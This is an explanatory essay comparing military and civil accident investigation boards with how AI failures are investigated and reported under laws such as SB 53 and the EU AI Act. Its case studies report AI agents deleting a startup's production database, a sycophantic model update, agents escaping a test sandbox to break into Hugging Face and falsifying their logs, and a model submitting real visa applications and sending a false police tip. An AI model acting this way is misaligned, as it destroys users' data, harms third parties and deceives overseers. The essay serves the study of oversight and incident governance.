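# Lessons from military accident investigation boards for investigating AI system failures

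## What military accident boards do, and how AI failures are investigated today

A military accident investigation board is a temporary team of officers and specialists that a commander appoints to find out why an aircraft crashed, a vehicle rolled over or a technician broke an arm. Armed forces have run such boards for decades, and their rules specify who may serve on one, what evidence it may collect and who must respond to its recommendations. Companies that build and use artificial intelligence have far fewer such rules. When an AI system leaks private data or destroys a customer's files, the company usually investigates itself and decides how much to publish.

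The US Air Force's practice is the easiest to study because the service publishes its rules in unusual detail. It calls an accident a *mishap*, meaning an unplanned event that causes death, injury, illness or property damage. The examples in the Air Force Safety Center's *Mishap investigation process* range from an aircraft crash to an ankle sprain at work.

A serious mishap can set off two inquiries. The *safety board* (formally the Safety Investigation Board) works only to prevent a recurrence. Under the governing rule, the Department of the Air Force's *Safety Investigations and Reports* (2021), the *legal board* (the Accident Investigation Board) serves "all other purposes." The U.S. Air Force's *Aerospace and Ground Accident Investigations* (2019) lists those purposes: a public report, a personal briefing for the families of the dead, and evidence for lawsuits, claims and discipline.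 The Army and the Navy hold the same kind of legal inquiry under other names. All three services keep it separate from the safety inquiry, mainly so that witnesses will talk.

The *convening authority* is the senior commander who orders an investigation, appoints the board and receives its report. For the worst mishaps, this is normally the head of the major command that owned the damaged equipment or employed the injured person. Major commands are very large. Air Combat Command, for example, has about 1,050 aircraft and 155,000 people.

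### The course of an Air Force investigation

After an accident, the commander of the nearest Air Force base appoints an interim board, which spends a day or two securing wreckage, records and early witness statements before the safety board takes over. The safety board nominally has 30 days to investigate, 15 to brief the convening authority and 3 to release its final message, though the Air Force Safety Center says investigations take roughly one to three months. Air Combat Command's *Air Force Safety and Mishap Investigations* (2025) divides the nominal month into a week to ten days of fact-gathering and interviews, two weeks of work on findings and recommendations, and then the presentation. A board that overruns must report why at day 30 and file another update at least every 30 days after that. The convening authority can accept the result, send the board back for more work, or dismiss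 the board and appoint a new one.

The safety board gives the legal board its factual material but not its confidential testimony or deliberations. The legal board must finish within 30 days of starting, unless it gets an extension. In cases of high public interest, the Air Force aims to brief the families within 180 days of the mishap, and the responsible commander must explain any delays at day 135. Meanwhile, the Air Force's chief of safety publishes an independent evaluation of a serious case within 90 days of the safety report. Each recommendation goes to a named office, which must carry it out, do something else instead, or formally accept the risk of doing nothing. That stage takes weeks to years.

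### What carries over to AI companies

The military is a useful comparison because one organisation owns the equipment, employs the people who run it, writes the rules they follow and has to keep operating after a crash. It can therefore trace causes well beyond what happened in the cockpit, and it has good reason to work quickly because the rest of the fleet may have the same fault. An AI developer is in much the same position when a model that has failed is still serving other customers.

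In other respects, such as control of the evidence, an AI company is very unlike an air force. An interim board can lock down electronic records, and base commanders must impound equipment when it asks. An AI product often involves a developer (the company that built the model), a deployer (the company that put it into a product), a cloud provider and a customer, each with some of the records. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that none of them can see every sign of harm. A developer can ask a customer for its logs but has no command authority over the customer.

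The manufacturer's role also differs between military and AI investigations. The Air Force bars contractors' representatives from primary membership of a safety board. Engineers from the firm that built the aircraft can advise the board, but they do not decide what caused the crash. When an AI system fails, the company that built it normally runs the whole inquiry. That company also cannot protect its findings as the Air Force can. The Air Force withholds a safety board's deliberations under an executive privilege that belongs to the heads of government agencies, and a private company cannot claim it.

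Crash investigators can draw on a great deal of settled knowledge about how metal breaks and engines fail, but nobody understands nearly as well how a training choice leads to an AI system's behaviour. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes that understanding as preliminary and gives an example in which even the developer could offer only a hypothesis about what had gone wrong.

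In *Unsafe at any AUC* (AUC is a common measure of a model's accuracy), Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) reject the idea that AI is an alien technology for which safety has to be reinvented. They point to the space shuttle Challenger, where a rubber seal failed in the cold. Some people at NASA and its contractors already knew about that risk, but the organisation did not act on it. An organisation can fail in this way whether the part is a seal or a neural network. The argument is convincing about rushed launches and ignored warnings, but it is less help to an investigator who has to establish why a model behaved as it did.

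### Causes outside the model

Military investigators know that an inquiry can easily stop at the person nearest the accident. Brigadier General Andrew Hilmes, then head of the Army's Combat Readiness Center, told Army Times in 2022 that human error accounted for 86 per cent of the aviation accidents his investigators saw and about 100 per cent of the ground accidents. He added that systemic factors also played a part in many of those cases. In every tactical vehicle accident the center had investigated since 2019, he said, the unit lacked a driver-training programme that met the standard. This finding would be more informative if we also knew how many units with equally poor training had no accidents. The driver's mistake is real, but the Army can give every driver better training.

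The missing training is a *sociotechnical cause*, meaning it lies in how people, organisations, rules and technology fit together rather than in one faulty part or one person's error. Researchers who study AI harms use the word similarly. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, treats harm as the combined result of a model's capability, how people interact with it and the setting in which it runs.

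In April 2026, for example, PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses, lost its live database in nine seconds. It was using the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, as an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks by using software tools. The agent was working in staging, an area for testing, when it sent one command to the cloud provider, Railway, that deleted the production data and the backups stored with it. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. An explanation that considers only the model is that the agent guessed when it should have checked. This is true but incomplete, and the agent gave much the same explanation in its output afterwards.

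TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reported that the founder, Jeremy Crane, put more weight on the systems around the agent. Railway stored backups on the same volume as the live data and let a single command erase both without confirmation. Its access tokens (the credentials that determine what a program may do) carried such broad permissions that an agent working on test material could reach live data. A separate backup would have let PocketOS restore its data after the same wrong guess, and a narrower token would have blocked the command. A confirmation step seems a weaker remedy, since an agent that is guessing might well confirm its own guess.

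Crane was a harmed customer with a reason to blame a supplier, so his account alone should not determine what happened. A safety board would also ask PocketOS who issued the token and whether anyone had checked that the backups would survive the loss of the original data.

Sometimes an AI system causes harm without malfunctioning. Kroll and colleagues cite a US healthcare model that helped allocate care to high-risk patients and used past costs as a stand-in for medical need. Because of wider inequalities, Black patients spend far less on healthcare for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated how much care they needed. Its developers had explicitly worried about bias but still missed this effect of using costs. An investigator who checked only whether the model predicted costs accurately could have found no fault.

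### Who investigates AI failures now

When an AI system fails, the company that built it usually investigates. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, which then began to flatter users and agree with them too readily, a failing that researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI published a review explaining why it had released the update. Its standard tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no test in the launch process tracked sycophancy. OpenAI also suspected that several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had combined to make the model sycophantic.

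That review examined how the company tests and launches its products as well as the model itself, as a safety board would want. But OpenAI chose the questions, held the evidence and decided what to publish, so outsiders had little way to tell whether it had examined the right things.

It is hard to tell how many developers have a team ready to do even this much. Sidhu and colleagues read the public safety frameworks of eleven developers, and about half described a dedicated arrangement for responding to and investigating incidents. Others, including OpenAI's and Cohere's, mentioned a response plan but gave no operational detail. Sidhu and colleagues acknowledge that companies may well do more than they publish. Outsiders occasionally get to examine a failure, as the evaluation group METR did after OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

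Everyone else depends on public databases, such as the AI Incident Database and the incident monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries. These draw on press reports and, in some cases, submissions from the public. They are good at recording incidents and who was harmed, but much weaker on causes. The monitor's entry on PocketOS, OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), records the outage and the lost data, and attributes the harm to the agent's "autonomous decision". A safety board would start its investigation there. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a blueprint for insuring AI agents, similarly criticizes explanations that stop at "the chatbot hallucinated". Poisoned training data, a hostile prompt or a badly written system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) can cause such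 a failure, and each needs a different fix.

The editors of these databases work from public information, but the evidence needed to establish a cause is usually private. The most valuable evidence is often the transcript, which records an agent's instructions, written reasoning, actions and results. Transcripts can contain personal data and trade secrets, and companies seldom release them voluntarily.

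A July 2026 survey by Sidhu and colleagues found inconsistency at nearly every stage of handling AI incidents. The OECD counts an event as an incident only if harm occurred, while the AI Incident Database also includes near harm. That database hosts several classification schemes but has not applied any of them to its whole collection. AI has no widely adopted system for capturing near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not. Automatic monitoring also leaves large gaps. In one study of cloud services for generative AI, people rather than monitors reported 38.3 per cent of the incidents.

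New reporting laws will produce more incident reports, but the reports alone will not explain why AI systems fail, and Sidhu and colleagues call incident analysis in AI safety "nascent". On the European Commission's template, companies describe what went wrong and the likely cause, then give the definitive cause in a final report. In 2025, Ezell and colleagues noted that the EU had not yet explained how companies should analyze causes or what evidence they should use.

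Their proposal comes closest in this literature to a working method for investigating AI agents. It sorts possible causes into system factors (training data, learning methods, the system prompt and the code that connects a model to its tools), contextual factors (the task, the tools and the information available to the agent) and cognitive errors (faults in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts). It then links each suspected cause to the evidence that could test it: activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and details of the tools. In the PocketOS case, the guess would be a cognitive error and the over-broad token would be a contextual factor. Anything in the model's training that made guessing likely would be a system factor, and Anthropic would hold most of the evidence about it.

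None of the three categories specifically covers the organisation that bought the tool, issued the token and relied on the backups. The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) has a level for organisational influences, which it places above supervision, working conditions and the individual act. Ezell and colleagues cite HFACS as an example from aviation, and Air Force boards use it to code their findings.

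## Deciding which events must be reported and investigated

The US military uses rules to decide, in most cases, whether an event warrants an investigation board. The Department of Defense's *Mishap Notification, Investigation, Reporting, and Record Keeping* (2011) binds all the services. Under this instruction, a unit first establishes whether an event caused harm and whether anyone intended the harm, since intended harm is not a mishap. The unit then checks the event against a list of 21 exemptions and assigns it a class based on the worst injury or the cost of the damage, whichever gives the higher class.

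### The military's severity classes

| Class | Harm to people | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| A | A death or permanent total disability | $2.5 million or more, or a destroyed aircraft (smaller drones excepted) |
| B | Permanent partial disability, or three or more people in hospital as inpatients | $600,000 to $2.5 million |
| C | An injury or illness that costs at least one day of work after the day it happened | $60,000 to $600,000 |
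| D | A lesser injury or illness that still has to go on record | $25,000 to $60,000 |
| E (Air Force) | None needed | Below the other classes, but worth reporting |

The Pentagon raised the dollar thresholds to their current levels in October 2019, but the instruction's published text still has the older ones, which start at $2 million for Class A. A mishap costing $2.2 million was Class A before the change and Class B after it, so totals for each class from before and after that date aren't directly comparable. The instruction defines only Classes A to D and leaves any others to each service. The Air Force uses Class E for events such as near collisions in the air, which may cost nothing.

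Every Class A, B, C or work-related Class D mishap requires a safety investigation. If a Class A or B mishap involves the design of a system, the office that manages the system must also analyze the hazards that contributed and recommend changes to the equipment, especially those that make human error less likely. An on-duty Class A mishap normally also requires a legal investigation, although this is optional if the only loss is government property.

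The military must hold a legal investigation when an accident is severe enough, and also when it expects a lawsuit or disciplinary action, when the public is likely to take a strong interest, or when it has lost an aircraft or space vehicle. An AI company could sensibly copy this arrangement, because people can have a strong claim to an explanation even when a failure causes little financial damage.

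The classes leave little room for argument, so a commander cannot decide that a fatality was too embarrassing to investigate. Their weakness is that they are based on the harm done, which depends partly on chance. The same brake failure might send one aircraft into a field and another into a fuel truck, and the two accidents would fall into different classes even though the brakes needed the same repair.

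An accident's cost also depends partly on what is counted. The Department of Defense includes repair work, decontamination and restitution, but excludes further damage to its own property during a rescue or salvage. PocketOS's 30-hour outage would be hard to classify under these rules. The working hours spent rebuilding the database would count, but a rental firm's lost bookings are not property damage in the ordinary sense.

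### Near misses and missing reports

The instruction does not require a safety investigation of a near miss. If a unit finds that no mishap occurred, it only has to consider treating the event as a near miss under its own service's guidance. Air Force personnel can also file hazard reports about dangers that have not yet led to an event, and can do so anonymously.

The military has stricter reporting rules for explosives and chemical agents. An event with explosives present can go into a special reporting group even if nothing explodes. An uncontrolled release of a chemical agent can qualify if enough escapes to create a serious potential for exposure, whether or not anyone falls ill. So the military already uses a threshold based on potential harm where the worst case is bad enough, and makes it workable by tying it to things people can observe or measure.

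The resulting data are far from complete. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, found that the services' safety centers did not collect standardized data on aviation mishaps and did not consistently record relevant information about training. That is a serious gap if poor training is one of the causes under study. Under-reporting is harder to measure because it leaves no record. It is probably worst for the least severe events, since a near miss may be known only to the crew that would have to explain it.

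A rise in near-miss reports may mean that more near misses are happening or that staff are more willing to report them. If an AI company set its staff a target of fewer reports, they would probably become less willing to report near misses.

### What the military system leaves out

The instruction exempts damage or injury that an enemy causes directly, including harm during manoeuvres made in response to a perceived threat. It also exempts sabotage, terrorism and other crimes. These exclusions keep the safety system focused on accidents, but they make it very important to decide what counts as an accident.

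Friendly fire falls within that boundary and requires both a safety investigation and a legal one, regardless of cost. The service that suffered the greater loss normally runs the safety investigation, while the combatant commander, who directs all US forces in a region, convenes the legal one. In December 2024, for example, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea. Both aviators ejected, and the Navy published its command investigation a year later. The 2003 shootdowns of allied aircraft by Patriot missile batteries involved much more automation.

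The arrangements for sharing lessons from friendly fire are out of date. The instruction, as amended in 2019, still makes US Joint Forces Command responsible for a joint database of causes, but the Pentagon closed that command in 2011.

A mistaken strike on civilians is harder to classify. The definition of friendly fire covers US and allied forces, officials, contractors, and aid or volunteer groups working alongside them, but not people who live near the target. The general definition of a mishap includes injuries that military activities cause to outsiders, but it excludes intended outcomes, and the crew intended to hit what it hit. One could argue that the strike is still a mishap because the crew never intended to kill civilians, and the instruction does not resolve this question.

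The armed forces examine strikes that harm civilians through command or legal inquiries and separate assessments of civilian harm. After a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021, seven of them children, the Air Force's inspector general investigated. He found confirmation bias and breakdowns in communication, but no violation of the law of war.

This gap will matter more as AI systems help to choose targets. Suppose a system uses an outdated map to recommend striking a building, an officer approves the strike, and the building turns out to be a clinic. A legal inquiry would examine whether the officer acted reasonably on the information available. It could properly clear the officer while the same map remained in use everywhere else. A safety board would be better suited to finding the fault, but the instruction does not clearly assign the case to one.

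The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, 3000.09, does not fill the gap. Its January 2023 edition requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also aims to prevent unintended engagements, meaning the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. But the directive deals mainly with designing, testing and approving weapons before use, and software that only recommends a target may not count as a weapon. A wrong recommendation that an officer catches in time is even more likely to go unreported, although such a near miss is probably the least harmful way for the military to learn of the fault.

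### California's threshold and the Hugging Face incident

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the first US state law to require developers of the most powerful models to report incidents. It recognises four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), or their alteration or theft, if this leads to death or injury;
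- harm from a catastrophic risk that comes to pass;
- loss of control of a model, if this causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring.

Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that the last kind also requires the deception to demonstrate a "materially increased" catastrophic risk. Under the bill, a catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident involving certain dangerous conduct. The bill text in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software, unless the model materially contributed. That exclusion could start an argument about causes before anyone has investigated them.

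A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must alert the authorities within 24 hours (a California Assembly committee analysis also describes this rule). The report needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model, according to the statute text on Counsel Stack, a legal research site. The US military has 45 days to notify the Pentagon of a serious mishap, but its notice must include causes and corrective actions.

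In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face while the company was measuring how well they could hack with their usual safety filters switched off. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, later reported that a state emergency official told a hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. Later disclosures showed that models from Anthropic and Meta had also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' live systems, and SB 53 did not cover those incidents either.

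KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives two reasons why the law did not require OpenAI to report the incident: it caused no death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running. The first reason is stronger, because the exclusion applies to deception during an evaluation *designed to elicit this behaviour*, and OpenAI was testing hacking skill, not whether its agents would deceive the company. According to Mission Local, the agents falsified parts of their own activity logs, so they came fairly close to the fourth category. Whether they met it depends on what counts as a materially increased risk of catastrophe, and a company deciding whether to report itself has an interest in reading that phrase narrowly.

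The Department of Defense does not count damage to its own equipment or property during authorised testing as a mishap if the damage was intentional or expected. This exemption covers a target drone destroyed by a test missile, but not a farmhouse hit by one. Under that rule, a break-in at another company during OpenAI's evaluation would not have been exempt.

A spokesperson for the state's emergency office told Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover every security breach at an AI company. That limit is reasonable, because an agency that receives thousands of routine security alerts will struggle to notice the important one. But a law about loss of control should distinguish routine breaches from cases where an AI system breaks out of a test and attacks another company.

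### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025 and which is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows California's approach but sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. The shorter deadline gets information to the state sooner, but developers still don't have to report events that fall below the threshold.

The EU has two sets of rules. Article 73 of its AI Act concerns high-risk systems, such as those that companies supply for hiring or for emergency medical triage. A provider must report an incident that leads, directly or indirectly, to:

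- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Providers normally have 15 days to report an incident, but only ten for a death and two for a disruption of critical infrastructure. In draft guidance published in September 2025, the European Commission interpreted "indirectly" broadly. If a system misreads a scan and a doctor then chooses the wrong treatment, the provider would still have to report the incident, even though the doctor made the decision. The reporting duty depends on the rules for high-risk systems, most of which the Commission proposed postponing in November 2025.

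The second set applies to the most capable general-purpose models, whatever their use. The Act requires their providers to report serious incidents without undue delay, and a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic signed, adds deadlines. For example, signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or a model copying its own weights to another machine. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* reports that OpenAI did notify EU authorities about Hugging Face. It recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. The EU's list of reportable incidents is much broader than California's, but it still consists mostly of harms.

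### The federal demands of October 2026

The US government responded differently to an incident that Anthropic disclosed. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a test in which a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. The practice copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said that nobody had compromised its systems.

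ABC News reported on 4 October that President Trump had just announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force" (*President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force*, 2026). Within days, the task force told companies to report any rogue behaviour involving their products and fix it immediately. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) described this as a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over the companies. The task force's leaders warned that they would not tolerate late notification or weak corrective action.

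The demand was broad but had little legal backing. The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting on 15 October, as Stan reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). It assigned Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary, to build a reporting system. In November it turned to incentives, urging agencies to limit companies' regulatory liability for 12 months to encourage reporting, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. Emergent is a software vendor, so its account warrants some caution. On 3 December the task force and company leaders set deadlines for four goals of their nonbinding accord. One of these, reported in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), was to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month.

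The day after the October meeting, three federal agencies published guidance that is more useful to an investigator. It sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train and evaluate highly capable agents, which *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (gHale, 2026) summarises. The guidance defines a *control incident* as significant uninstructed action by an agent that compromises the policies, controls or security measures meant to limit its task or preserve human oversight, even if nobody outside the developer is affected. A *control near-miss* is an event that stops short of this but creates a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of it.

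These definitions cover what California's law misses, and the visa applications appear to fit them well. However, Hoefer explains that an event is not primarily a control incident if an outsider's hidden instructions caused the agent's behaviour. A company may be unable to tell whether that happened until someone has examined the transcript, so it would do better to report the event first and classify it later.

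A reporting rule must also specify when the deadline starts to run. Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the department in early October. A deadline that runs from discovery, as California's does, would not have started for about two months. The military sometimes counts from the event, as with its 48-hour limit for reporting friendly fire. Nobody can report an event they have not noticed, but a deadline that runs from the event at least exposes poor monitoring as a failure in its own right.

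### Testing the thresholds on four events

Four invented events show how these rules differ. In the first, a hospital's triage tool, built on a leading general-purpose model, ranks a patient too low and the patient dies. In the second, a purchasing agent exceeds its spending limit and loses its owner $40 million. In the third, an agent under test breaks out of its isolated environment, but engineers stop it before it leaves the developer's network. In the fourth, a tax assistant makes the same small mistake for a million users, costing each $5. In the military column, the severity classes apply by analogy and financial loss counts as damage.

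| Event | Military classes | California SB 53 | EU rules | Federal control-incident guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A death | Class A | Probably not: a bad ranking is not obviously a loss of control | Yes, within ten days | No: the tool broke no control |
| A $40 million loss | Class A | No: no injury, and far below $1 billion | Perhaps, as serious harm to property | Fits the definition, but the guidance is for training and evaluation |
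| A contained escape | Near miss | Only if deception showed a materially greater catastrophic risk | Probably not, unless it was a serious cybersecurity breach | Yes, but voluntary |
| A small error, a million times | Class A if someone adds up the losses, otherwise nothing | No | Probably not, unless it breached fundamental rights | No |

A threshold based on actual harm covers the death and the financial loss but misses the escape, which may be the most informative of the four events. A threshold based on potential harm covers all three, since any event that did serious harm had the potential to do it. It still misses the tax assistant, because each mistake could at worst cost someone $5. Only a rule that adds up repeated errors would cover that case. The military definition of a mishap allows for this by including a "series of events", but somebody has to notice that the events are related.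 A deployer with a million users can do that much more easily than any single user.

The main objection to a potential-based threshold is that it requires a judgement about something that did not happen. Companies will tend to judge their own escapes harmless, and cautious ones may send the regulator too many trivial reports. An AI law could avoid much of this problem by following the example of the explosives rule. It could name observable events, such as an agent crossing the boundary of its test environment, using credentials that nobody gave it or altering its own logs, and require a short report of each one. The regulator could then reserve full investigations for serious harm and the escapes that look most dangerous.

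## Choosing the investigators and giving them powers

A US Air Force board investigating a serious crash has a president, usually a colonel, who runs the inquiry and is responsible for its report. An investigating officer formally trained in accident investigation manages the daily work. A pilot who flies the same type of aircraft reconstructs what the crew did, and a maintenance officer examines the wreckage and repair records. A flight surgeon covers injuries, illness and fatigue, while a human-factors specialist studies how workload, displays and training shaped the crew's decisions. The Air Force Safety Center also sends a representative, who has often worked on more crashes than the other members combined.

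The board president comes from outside the wing that had the accident (a wing is the main unit on a base, often several thousand people), and the other core members normally do too. The Department of the Air Force forbids a convening authority to pick anyone with a personal interest in the result. Reservists need an extra check because they may have civilian jobs at an airline or an aircraft maker. At least one member must equal or outrank the most senior person directly involved in the accident, because a captain would find it hard to press a colonel about a bad order.

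The manufacturer's engineers may only advise, but they know how a part should behave and often have the only equipment that can test it. They usually pay their own travel costs. The U.S. Air Force's *Participation in a Military or Civil Aircraft Accident Safety Investigation* (2004), a joint instruction of the US services, keeps outside experts away from witnesses who speak under a promise of confidentiality, unless the board has appointed those experts.

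### The commander's conflict of interest

These rules keep the unit that had the crash from investigating itself, but they do much less to make the board independent of the command above that unit. The convening authority is normally the head of the major command, whose headquarters decides how many hours pilots fly, how many mechanics each base gets and how quickly a unit deploys again. If one of those decisions helped cause the crash, the board, whose president may hope for another promotion, has to say so to the general who made it.

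There are still good reasons for the arrangement. A commander can order witnesses to appear and bases to hand over equipment within hours. Few people outside the service know how to fly or repair a secret aircraft. A general who accepts a finding about poor training can change the training the next week, whereas an outside body could only recommend the change.

By default, an Air Force command investigates its own losses, but there is a partial safeguard. The chief of safety can take over any investigation, and one command can pass a case to another if both commanders and the chief of safety agree. When several commands are involved, they have 24 hours to settle who will investigate, and the chief of safety decides if they can't.

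The Air Force keeps safety boards' deliberations confidential, so it is hard to know how often the conflict distorts their findings. The best-documented disputes concern legal boards, which the major commands also convene. In April 2010 a CV-22 Osprey aircraft crashed in Afghanistan, killing four people. Brigadier General Donald Harvel, the board's president, concluded that a loss of engine power had contributed. The convening authority, Lieutenant General Kurt Cichowski, published a dissent. Harvel later told reporters that the command had pressed him to change his finding. Nobody recovered the flight recorder, so Cichowski may have been right about the engines. The public could read both opinions, which would not have been possible with a safety board.

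In a second case, Captain Jeffrey Haney died in Alaska in November 2010 after a malfunction in his F-22 fighter cut off his oxygen. The legal board mainly blamed Haney for how he responded. In 2013 the Pentagon's inspector general found that the evidence in the board's report did not support that conclusion. The Air Force stood by the board.

Boards can be tougher than this on their own side. After a B-1 bomber crashed at Ellsworth Air Force Base in January 2024, the legal board criticised the squadron's leadership, discipline and culture as well as the crew's errors. The squadron, however, was several levels below the headquarters that convened the board. The examples are too few to establish a rate, but they fit the expectation that boards can criticise units below the convening authority fairly freely and have more trouble criticising decisions made at its own level.

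### Britain's response to the Nimrod crash

The United Kingdom changed its system after an accident whose causes lay well above the level of any single base. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a patrol aircraft derived from a 1940s airliner, caught fire over Afghanistan just after refuelling in the air. All 14 people aboard died. The air force's own board of inquiry concluded that fuel had probably reached a very hot pipe. It also found that the aircraft's safety case, the written argument that it was safe to fly, had misjudged this hazard.

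The government then asked a barrister, Charles Haddon-Cave, to examine how the aircraft came to be flying in that condition. His Nimrod Review took 22 months and appeared in October 2009. The review found that BAE Systems had left more than 40 per cent of the hazards open and about 30 per cent unclassified in the safety case it wrote. QinetiQ, which the Ministry of Defence had hired as an independent adviser, signed off work it had not properly read. Haddon-Cave also traced the failure to years of reorganisation and to a target of cutting the military's logistics costs by 20 per cent. He named individuals in the ministry and both companies.

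A board of air force officers would have struggled to write that report. Haddon-Cave needed time and independence from the chain of command. He managed without a court's power to compel witnesses because ministers had told the department to cooperate. QinetiQ's failure is at least as relevant to AI. It was separate from the manufacturer and its role was described as independent, but it still failed as a check. An outside auditor hired by an AI company could easily fail in the same way.

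In 2010 the ministry created the Military Aviation Authority to regulate military flying, and a permanent team of military air accident investigators followed. In 2015 both became part of a new Defence Safety Authority, which also covers land and sea. Its Defence Accident Investigation Branch keeps trained investigators on call to go to the scene, gather the first evidence and advise the authority's director general, who decides whether to convene a full service inquiry. The head of the air force, army or navy no longer makes that decision for a serious accident.

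This removes the Air Force's main conflict and keeps most of its advantages, since the investigators are military personnel, hold clearances and can reach a base quickly. A smaller conflict remains because the Defence Safety Authority also houses the regulators, so investigators looking into a weak safety rule would be examining their colleagues' work. The authority still belongs to the Ministry of Defence, which sets its budget.

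The US Army has made its accident investigations partly independent of the local command. Its Combat Readiness Center sends its own investigators to the worst accidents.

### The National Transportation Safety Board

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates civil aviation accidents in the US and major accidents in other kinds of transport. It began in 1967 with ties to the Department of Transportation, and Congress separated it in 1974 because the department's own rules and inspectors could be part of an accident's cause. The president appoints its five members for five-year terms, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three can belong to one party. The board can enter an accident site, take evidence and issue subpoenas, but it can't order anyone to adopt its recommendations.

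The NTSB relies heavily on the companies it investigates. Under its party system, it admits organisations whose staff, products or services were involved in the accident, and their experts join working groups on subjects such as the airframe. An NTSB investigator chairs each group. According to the 2004 instruction, the NTSB turns away representatives of insurers and of people claiming damages. The parties help to collect facts, but only NTSB staff analyse the cause. A party can submit a written view, which goes into the record. The NTSB's five board members then vote on the findings and probable cause at a meeting that the public and the press may attend.

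A manufacturer that is a party to an NTSB investigation learns a lot about the case while facing lawsuits over the same crash. The research organisation RAND warned about this conflict in a 2000 study for the NTSB. The NTSB can punish abuse, though not very severely. In 2024, after a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX in flight, Boeing gave reporters details of the investigation without permission. The NTSB cut off the company's access to its investigative information but let it remain a party.

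The NTSB doesn't normally investigate purely military crashes. But when a military aircraft and a civil one collide in the US, the Department of the Air Force recognises that the NTSB has priority over all the evidence, although the service may still run its own inquiry. On 29 January 2025, for example, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet collided near Washington. Transportation Today's *Democratic senators reintroduce legislation strengthening FAA's safety management system* puts the death toll at 67. The NTSB looked beyond the two crews and found multiple failures in how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the civil regulator, ran its own system for spotting hazards, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026). An investigator that belonged to the FAA would have found it much more awkward to report those failures.

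The NTSB took almost exactly a year to reach its findings, while an Air Force safety board nominally has 48 days. The difference matters less because the NTSB can issue urgent recommendations early, as it did about helicopter routes within six weeks of the collision. Its independence also has limits. In May 2025 President Trump dismissed the board's vice chair, Alvin Brown, long before his term was due to end.

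### The Cyber Safety Review Board

Computing briefly had a body that people compared with the NTSB, the Cyber Safety Review Board. President Biden called for it in a 2021 executive order, and the Department of Homeland Security ran it from early 2022. It had up to 20 part-time members, including officials from agencies such as the FBI and the National Security Agency and people from companies and research groups. A senior Homeland Security official chaired it, and Heather Adkins, a Google security executive, was the deputy chair.

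The board had no subpoena power and depended on companies to cooperate. Even so, its best report, published in 2024, was severely critical of Microsoft. Hackers linked to China had used a stolen Microsoft key in 2023 to read the email of senior US officials. The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It also found that Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had obtained the key, although the company had published a probable explanation months earlier. Microsoft corrected that account only after repeated questions from the board. Adkins, whose employer competes with Microsoft, stood aside from the review.

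This is decent evidence that a board can learn a lot without subpoenas, at least when the supplier sells to the government and the victims are cabinet officials. A startup with no federal contracts would have less reason to help. The board's choice of subjects is less encouraging. Biden ordered the board to begin with the SolarWinds hack, in which Russian spies reached government networks through a software update. The board instead reviewed a flaw in widely used free software, and never produced a SolarWinds report. Some of the agencies represented on the board had been victims of that hack, so some members would have had to judge their own employers.

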